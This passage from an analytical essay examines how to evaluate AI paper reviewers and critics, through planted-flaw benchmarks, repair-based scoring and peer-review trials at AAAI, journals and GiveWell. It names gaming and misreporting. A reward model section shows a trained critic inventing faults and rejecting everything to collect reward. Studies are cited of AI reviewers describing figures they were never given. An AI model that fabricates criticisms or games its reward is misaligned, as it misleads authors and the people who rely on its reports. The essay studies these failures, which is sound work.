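Dycke and Gurevych tested automatic reviewers on 133 papers from major AI conferences, with 391 broken versions and 540 reworded ones. They measured the number of topics related to the research logic in each review, the share of positive statements and the overall score. None of these measures differed significantly between broken and reworded papers for any automatic reviewer.

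A null result could mean the measures were too insensitive, so the researchers added an artificial reviewer, which they call an oracle. For each new version of a paper, the oracle paraphrased an existing review of the original. If the new version's reasoning was broken, the oracle also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. All three measures detected the difference. The oracle's average effect was 1.70 times the ordinary variation between reviews of reworded papers, while the best real reviewer's was 0.13 times that variation.

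The oracle had an easier task than the comparison suggests, because it kept paraphrasing one review while the real reviewers wrote a new one each time. Their reviews changed a great deal even when only the paper's wording changed. Dycke and Gurevych measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of statements they shared divided by the number of distinct statements in either. Between the original and a reworded version, this overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.57 across the reviewers. A real reviewer could therefore have added the oracle's comment in some cases without producing a clear effect. The experiment does rule out a large and regular response to broken reasoning.

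It was somewhat uncertain whether the edits created real flaws. Human annotators judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their chance-corrected agreement was low, at 0.20. Some edits only inserted a word such as "significant", and readers can reasonably differ over whether that breaks an argument.

The models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are also old. Given the detection rates from 2026, current models would probably show an effect. The design remains more relevant than the result. Clanuwat has since built a benchmark that also tests whether a reviewer can follow an argument, using logical contradictions inserted into conference papers, and reports high detection for a system that studies the manuscript in detail before writing anything.

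Dycke and Gurevych offer a good explanation for why earlier studies found detection rates of around 40% even for GPT-4o-mini. A model can spot a mistake in a famous formula by remembering the correct version. Memory doesn't help it notice that a conclusion goes beyond the paper's results, because that requires comparing two passages. A critic that never checks whether the argument holds together may therefore get a respectable average on a benchmark that mixes these errors.

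### Finding a flaw and treating it as important

A fatal flaw counts fully towards the detection rate even if the review mentions it 37th in a list of 51 comments, among minor problems such as a badly labelled axis. To learn whether the critic understood the flaw's importance, researchers also have to record where the review ranks it and whether inserting the flaw changes the recommendation.

Hamroun's figures show why the recommendation alone isn't enough. Four models reviewed the 200 articles as published, before anyone had planted a flaw, and 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) asked for major revision or rejection. The share ranged from 17.5% for the most lenient model to 100% for the harshest. If a model asks for major revision or rejection of every published article, it will do the same for nearly every damaged one, so an editor can't use its recommendation to tell them apart. The articles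 had passed editorial review at leading journals, but some may still have had serious faults, so part of the harshness may have been deserved. However, the models disagreed too much for all of them to be good judges of how serious the faults were.

The models also missed many of the flaws that Hamroun planted, with detection rates between 17.0% and 60.5%. A severe verdict therefore did not show that a model had read closely. AI reviewers similarly treated many minor concerns as decisive in Jin's comparison with human priorities, but that evidence depended on accepting the human decisions.

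Leniency can also accompany poor reading. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers gave inflated scores, failed to detect errors and described figures they had not been given. When the researchers supplied the figures, scores rose slightly and error detection fell. A reviewer that gives higher scores while detecting fewer errors is probably responding to how complete the paper looks.

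One possible remedy is to make the system search for errors before it forms an opinion. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) tested this and found that reviews became both more critical and more discriminating, particularly about technical quality and rigour of argument. The second result matters more, because a longer list of errors could make a reviewer harsher towards every paper.

Most planted flaws can't test whether a critic recognizes which errors matter, because researchers graded them on something other than importance. Zubeldia and colleagues use three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant, but the levels mainly describe how glaring an error is. Percentages that add up to more than 100 count as blatant even in a table of background information, where they may affect nothing. A slightly misquoted measurement is subtle, but it could undermine a paper whose whole point is to dispute that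 measurement. The systems generally detected flaws more often at higher severity levels, which shows that they notice glaring errors more readily, but not that they notice the errors on which the conclusion depends.

A similar question arises with the clinical-trial study. Гоменюк mentions biased allocation of patients and ethics approval among the issues models can flag. Biased allocation can invalidate a trial's conclusion, because the patients who got the treatment may have been healthier to begin with. Missing ethics approval is a serious failing, but it may not weaken the evidence for the treatment. A single detection rate counts the two equally. Гоменюк also warns that an error in an article doesn't establish that the underlying research is fundamentally flawed.

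A better experiment would plant two flaws that are equally easy to see, one of them more central to the claim than the other. The memo could state in one sentence that the test questions came from the manual, and in another that the manager asked only 12 staff. Any attentive critic would find both. An engaged critic would list the manual problem first, and correcting it would change the critic's overall verdict much more than correcting the other.

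### Scoring a critique by the repair

Correcting the fault can also be the test. If a critique identifies what is wrong with an answer, someone who follows it should be able to produce a better one. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, score critiques in this way. A model receives a question and a proposed solution, writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and the critique counts as good if the final answer is right:

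$$\text{score} = \text{share of questions with a correct final answer after the critique}.$$

The benchmark uses five sets of mathematical problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions. These have definite answers, so a program can mark the results without anyone judging the critique. Models criticise their own solutions in one part, criticise other models' solutions in another, and go through several rounds in a third.

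Tang and colleagues wanted to replace a common method that checks only the critic's verdict on whether the solution is correct. They had people rate critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that relies on this method:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Of the low-quality critiques, 86% had the right verdict and would have passed. Critiques with wrong verdicts were more likely to be good (78%) than those with right ones (68%). That difference may be noise, but in this sample a right verdict did not indicate a better critique.

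The repair test is stricter, but a vague critique can still pass it. Suppose the memo had given 480 out of 500 as 86%, and the critic wrote only "Please check the figures". A competent model would divide 480 by 500, get 96% and correct the memo. The critique would get full marks, although the model might have fixed the error without it. In RealCritic the same model writes both the critique and the correction, so it can ignore its critique and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut, and adjusted the prompt and added a check afterwards to discourage it.

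A control run would expose the problem. The researchers would give the same model the same faulty solution and ask for a correction without any critique. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it then repairs 60 solutions out of 100:

| What the model receives with the faulty solution | Repaired out of 100 | Gain over no critique |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 60 | None |
| "Please check the figures" | 61 | 1 |
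| A critique written for a different solution | 57 | −3 |
| A critique that names the wrong step | 80 | 20 |

Compared with the first row, the vague critique is almost worthless, but without that row it would seem about three-quarters as good as the specific one. The mismatched critique is a useful second control because it shows whether any critical-sounding text makes the model more careful. If the critic writes its own corrections, researchers should also pass the critique to a separate model that usually can't solve the problem alone, so that any improvement is much more likely to come from the critique.

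Tang and colleagues provide part of such a control by comparing the results with how well each model solves the problems directly. When models criticised their own work, only o1-mini improved, and some of the others fell below their starting level. Raw scores after correction would not have shown this, because a strong model that made a few of its answers worse could still outscore a weak one that fixed several.

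Multiple-choice questions also need a control for guessing. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. If the critic says only "This answer is wrong", and it is, the model can rule out that option and guess among the other three, which raises its chances to 33% even though the critic gave no reason.

A good critique can also fail the repair test. Critique A is a serious objection to the edited memo, but a model can't repair the memo by rewriting it, because the manager would have to collect new test questions. The test therefore suits faults that the repairer can correct, which are common in mathematics and programming but less common in empirical research. Philosophy usually has no marking key either.

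For texts like these, researchers can repair the position themselves and test the critic again. They would restore the sentence saying that the questions came from customers' calls, then ask for another review. If the critic had engaged the claim, complaint A should disappear or become an objection to the restored sentence. If A comes back unchanged, the critic was never responding to what the memo said about its questions.

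### Rewarding a critic for its reasons

Choosing the wrong score does more harm in training than in evaluation, because the critic learns whatever the score rewards. Consider a critic that receives a reward whenever it correctly rejects a flawed solution. Suppose that it finds the real flaw in a share $k$ of these solutions and rejects them. In the others it finds nothing, but still rejects a share $g$ of them on a hunch and makes up a reason. It collects a reward for a share

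$$k + (1-k)g$$

of the flawed solutions, and the proportion of those rewards that go to invented reasons is

$$\frac{(1-k)g}{k + (1-k)g}.$$

With $k = 0.4$ and $g = 0.5$, the critic is rewarded 70% of the time, and 43% of the rewards go to critiques with invented faults. Training makes the entire rewarded critique more likely, including any invented fault. The critic can also increase its reward by raising $g$, without finding any more flaws. It then loses some reward on correct solutions because it rejects them more often, but if 80% of the training solutions are flawed, a critic that rejects everything is right 80% of the time.

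One remedy is to compare the critic's reasons with a person's, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does by rewarding critiques that match ones people wrote. An invented fault then earns little reward, because the person is unlikely to have invented the same one. But a sound objection also earns little if the person didn't think of it. This is a minor problem for a mathematical solution with one wrong step, where two competent critics should name the same step, but a serious one for research papers. Kim and colleagues' human reviewers overlapped so little that this method would have given them no reward for most of their own comments.

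Of the two questions, whether the reported faults justify the score is closer to engagement. B would pass a check on whether faults exist, because the manager did ask only 12 people. But if the critic used B to give the memo a score of 0, a good meta-verifier should reject that score because the fault is too small to justify it. It would accept the same score if the critic gave A as the reason.

The meta-verifier can accept objections that no person has made, which is an advantage over matching. But a critic in training may learn to exploit it, like any other model judge. To test for this, researchers could plant an error in a proof and write two critiques that both give the proof a score of 0, one naming the planted error and the other naming a plausible fault that isn't there. Both verdicts are correct, so a meta-verifier that rates the first critique higher must be responding to the reasons.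 The researchers could repeat the test with false objections collected during training, which would be harder to reject than any they made up themselves.

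## What authors and editors say about AI reviews in use

Papers submitted to a real conference or journal have no planted flaws, so organisers who try AI reviews there usually ask authors, reviewers and editors how well the reviews worked. Authors are especially worth asking because they know what their conclusions depend on. But they also have a stake in the answer, since a criticism of a central claim can take months to address, while a criticism of a minor one may take an afternoon.

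### The AAAI-26 trial

AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers a labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews, and the AI review replaced none of them. Biswas and colleagues built the system on GPT-5 and had it examine each paper in five stages. In the "story" stage, it assessed what the paper contributes and whether the evidence supports its main account, which is close to identifying and testing the claims the paper's argument depends on. The other stages covered presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run programs to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote the final version. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language, and people inspected the ones it flagged. The second model did not see the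 papers, so it could not have detected a review that misrepresented a paper's claims.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 planted flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. It caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The significance stage caught 53% of the flaws that concerned a paper's significance, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%, so the system found at least 8% of these flaws and then left them out.

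The organisers attached an optional survey to every review, human or AI. Authors and committee members rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. Of the 5,834 responses, only 575 came from authors rating an AI review, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. Adding committee members' ratings of AI reviews raises that maximum to 8.7%. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to respond may differ from those who didn't.

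The AI reviews did better on six of the nine qualities the survey compared. The table gives their five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Quality of the review | Which did better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | AI | 0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent hadn't considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggested useful changes to the presentation | AI | 0.54 |
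| Suggested useful changes to the research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Was thorough | AI | 0.48 |
| Avoided overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Avoided technical errors of its own | Human | 0.22 |
| Avoided wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

These differences are less exact than they look because the averages pool authors with committee members, and authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors gave every review a 0 and committee members gave every review a 1, the AI reviews would come out 0.37 ahead although nobody preferred them. The mix of respondents can't be the whole explanation, because Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and found that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The pooled figures may still exaggerate or understate the size of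 the preference.

No question covered whether a review had addressed the paper's central claim. The statement about minor issues comes closest, and the AI reviews compared worst on it. The 320 written comments are consistent with this. Their most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. One author found the review impressively thorough but thought it sometimes leaned towards "exhaustive checklists" and away from judging which issues most affected the contribution. That fits Jin's finding that AI reviewers treat too many concerns as decisive. However, the complaint about poor judgement is partly about novelty, which usually has little to do with whether a review engages with the paper's central claim.

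Nearly half of the committee members who responded (46.6%) agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and slightly more (49.4%) agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. An AI review might leave opinions unchanged because it raised only minor points like B, or because it raised A after a human reviewer had already done so. The survey can't distinguish these cases.

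### Opus against well-paid experts

Conference reviewers are often overworked, so AI reviews may outperform theirs without being very good. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with human reviews written under unusually good conditions. They used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about their reviews, 88% rated the quality as high or very high.

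Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, the judge, first decided which of seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses or sources, were relevant to the paper. It then compared each pair of AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

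*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one every time. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that either review came from a model, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Those judgements covered only ten pairs of reviews, so they are weaker evidence than judgements of 30 different pairs would be. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources.

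Li's first objection is that a model judge is likely to share the AI reviewer's habits. King and Worthington had anticipated part of this by choosing a judge from a different company. They also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests, so style or length is unlikely to explain the result. The judge and the reviewer could still share standards for what makes a criticism good, and there is evidence that models from different companies make similar judgments.

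The editors' choices answer that objection better, but not Li's other objection, that they hadn't read the papers closely enough. King and Worthington can partly answer this one. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the main ranking used only the two reviews, but that GPT-5.5 later repeated it with the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. This eases the worry about straw men, which a judge can't detect without the paper. But the judge was again a model, so the study has no verdict from a person who knew the paper well.

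Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, credits the study with a wide range of checks but relays further criticisms that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, and that a language model wrote the criteria for comparing the reviews. Dolan, by contrast, describes these criteria, a set of seven areas, as rapidPeer's own. In either case, nobody compared them with criteria that people had drawn up independently.

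The instructions to the human reviewers matter more for engagement. RapidPeer tells reviewers to be comprehensive and to make constructive suggestions throughout the paper. King and Worthington contrast this with journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw on page 3 so that they can stop reading. Their complaint is fair, but a reviewer of the memo who followed rapidPeer's instructions would list A, B and every unclear sentence, and a model can do that without tiring. The study is good evidence that Opus 4.8 gives authors more accurate and extensive advice than a paid expert does, but much weaker evidence about which of them would have put A first. King and Worthington also say they didn't measure whether the reviews improved the papers.

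### Why the journal studies disagree

For *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (2026), Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi contacted 408 authors whose papers had gone through Review Commons, which reviews life-science preprints without deciding whether to publish them. Each author could compare the human reviews with one by an AI tool called qed. Of the 126 who took part, 109 rated both on seven qualities. The human reviews scored higher on five, and the two were about equal on clarity and politeness.

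One of the five was "critical", meaning that the review accurately identified the most relevant gaps. This question comes closest in these surveys to measuring engagement, and the people answering it knew the papers best. Their preference for the human reviews is striking because qed is designed for this task. It breaks a paper into a tree of claims and looks for gaps in the support for each one.

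The comparison put the AI at a disadvantage, though. The authors judging the reviews knew which one was the AI's, and they compared it with the combined comments of typically three people. A rough estimate from Kim and colleagues' data is that three reviewers together notice more than twice as many valid points as one. An AI reviewer could therefore notice twice as many as any one of the three and still notice fewer than the group. Two of the study's authors founded qed and had reason to hope for the opposite result, which makes this one more believable. The third manages Review Commons.

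Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reports with human ones on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal. The human reports raised more detailed and varied points. Klotzbücher and colleagues add that the AI reviews paid less attention to interpretation and originality. Variety is a poor guide to engagement, because a review can raise many different points without addressing the claim under review. Interpretation is more relevant, since it concerns what a paper's results support.

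In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result from a cardiology journal. Two investigators rewrote 41 AI reviews and 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts in a common format to hide signs of AI writing, such as bullet points. Two editors then scored the reviews from 0 to 2 on seven criteria without being told which were AI-generated. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the AI reviews were significantly better on five criteria. By their own statistical threshold, the AI reviews were also significantly better on a sixth, comprehension of the manuscript.

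One of the five was "focus", the relevance of the comments to the manuscript's core content. The AI reviews averaged 1.93 on it and the human reviews 1.68. Only three scores were possible, so an average of 1.93 means that nearly every AI review got full marks, and the scale couldn't separate a good choice of target from an excellent one. A review may not even have needed a target to score well. D would probably score well, since the evaluation is part of the memo's core content.

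Zancanaro and colleagues considered agreement with the journal's decision more important than these scores. The AI reviews' recommendations matched the decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts, and the majority of human reviewers matched it for 23 of the 32 on which they did not tie. The AI came close to the human rate even though the journal had the human reviews when it decided. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, a letter with nearly the same title, Matsubara (2026) objects that the decision is a poor measure of a manuscript's value. One journal rejected a paper of Matsubara's that a higher-ranked journal then accepted after minor formatting changes. The cardiology data support the objection, because all the manuscripts the journal rejected have since been published.

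The next table sets the five studies side by side.

| Study | Basis of the comparison | Which did better overall |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Ratings by authors and committee members who knew which reviews were AI | AI |
| King and Worthington | Blind choices by a model and three former editors | AI |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Blind scores from two editors | AI |
| Lemberger and colleagues | Ratings by authors who knew which review was AI | Human |
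| Rajakumar and colleagues | Detail and variety of the points raised | Human |

In both studies that used editors, the editors preferred the AI reviews. Authors preferred the AI reviews in one study and the human reviews in the other. The quality of the human reviews may partly explain these preferences. AAAI needed a committee of more than 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous year's, and had to recruit less experienced reviewers. The authors in Lemberger and colleagues' study had comments from several reviewers at a specialised service. The AI reviewers also differed, ranging from an early version of qed to Opus 4.8.

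The two surveys of authors conflict less on individual criteria than their overall verdicts suggest. AI reviews tend to do better on precision, thoroughness and the detection of technical errors. Human reviews did better on insight in Lemberger and colleagues' survey, and the AAAI respondents, who otherwise liked the AI reviews, complained most about big-picture judgement. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally don't find AI review better than human review. That is too strong a summary of the AAAI ratings, but it is defensible for someone who cares mainly about whether a review reaches the core scientific issues.

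### AI feedback for human reviewers

Models can also comment on what human reviewers write. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at the ICLR 2025 conference, which received 11,603 submissions. The aim was to reduce the number of uninformative reviews. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a model sent feedback that only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the feedback. The model commented on more than 20,000 reviews.

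The feedback made reviewers' comments more specific. Reviews were randomly assigned to receive it, so this is much better evidence of causation than a survey can provide. Li wants human reviews to stay free of AI influence but accepts that the feedback helped and suggests that journals consider something similar.

A critique can become more specific without engaging the claim more. Suppose a human reviewer of the memo writes D, and a model asks what exactly should be more thorough. The reviewer might revise D into A if they were worried about where the test questions came from, or into B if they were thinking of the small staff survey. Both are more specific than D and more useful to the manager, but only A engages the memo. The reviewer still chooses the target, so the model's feedback can bring out a good objection only if the reviewer has one.

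### GiveWell's criticism of its own research

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends where to donate, has used AI to look for weaknesses in its own work. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes its trial on six areas of grantmaking, which aimed to find problems that might "significantly affect our conclusions". This criterion is close to the loss test, and the people applying it had written the research and knew what its conclusions depended on.

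One useful critique of GiveWell's research on malaria bed nets was that improvements in housing might explain some of the fall in deaths that GiveWell attributes to the nets. This is an undercutting criticism, because the nets may have caused less of the fall even if GiveWell is right about its size. It engages the research because the case for funding nets depends on how many deaths they prevent.

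*GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a reply by an outside reader, puts the useful share of GiveWell's AI critiques at roughly 15 to 30%. GiveWell's staff spent about 75 minutes per programme sorting through the output and discarded most critiques as irrelevant or based on misunderstandings. The models' estimates of how much a problem would change GiveWell's figures often had no support. The models could sometimes identify a claim worth questioning, but people had to work out how much depended on it.

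Three critiques raised issues that GiveWell staff were already planning to investigate but hadn't included in the material they gave the models. A reader pointed out that the models might have seen these ideas in training, and GiveWell replied that its public writings on those topics hadn't mentioned them either. These cases are a little like tests with planted flaws, since staff already knew about the issues and the models apparently didn't.

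The outside reader blames the low success rate on GiveWell's method of having a model write critiques in a single pass, and built a six-stage system to replace it. GiveWell has since built its own multi-agent system, which it says performs better, so the share of useful critiques has probably risen. Its staff found the original method most worthwhile for programmes they had studied less, such as syphilis treatment. They hadn't rigorously tested whether researchers would have found as much by spending the same 75 minutes reading the literature themselves.

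### What satisfaction can show about engagement

GiveWell's staff had to decide what to do about each critique, whereas most survey respondents only say whether a review was good. Suppose the manager receives two reviews of the memo. One raises B, corrects some spelling and suggests a clearer chart. The other raises only A. The manager can deal with the first review by Friday, but the second means collecting real customers' questions and running the test again. The first review has little bearing on the case for deployment, yet it would naturally seem more constructive.

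Li accepts that authors may prefer whichever review requires less work from them. This possible bias is a serious concern because some models are very lenient. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2% of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, while human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) describes an experiment with 137 papers submitted to a language-processing conference. Four of the six OpenAI models tested accepted nearly all of them, and even GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds, although the conference had accepted less than a quarter.

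Both successful and unsuccessful authors rated AAAI's AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, so the AI reviews' high ratings probably weren't mainly due to authors resenting human reviews they could blame for a rejection. The AI reviews also couldn't win authors over with a favourable verdict, because they made no recommendations.

AAAI's authors also didn't have to answer the AI reviews point by point. An author who can skip thirty trivial comments may be grateful for the two good ones, but would be less grateful if a journal required a reply to all thirty-two. Li found no study of AI reviews under that requirement. The AAAI ratings may therefore overstate how satisfied authors would be with the same reviews at a journal.

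A survey could measure engagement better by asking authors, before they see any reviews, which claim their conclusion most depends on. After reading each criticism, they would say which claim it disputes and what they would have to give up if it were right. Authors might still play down a damaging criticism, but the organisers could compare the claim it disputes with the one the author named in advance. The manager who had written "the test questions resemble customers' questions" would find it hard to dismiss A as a minor point.
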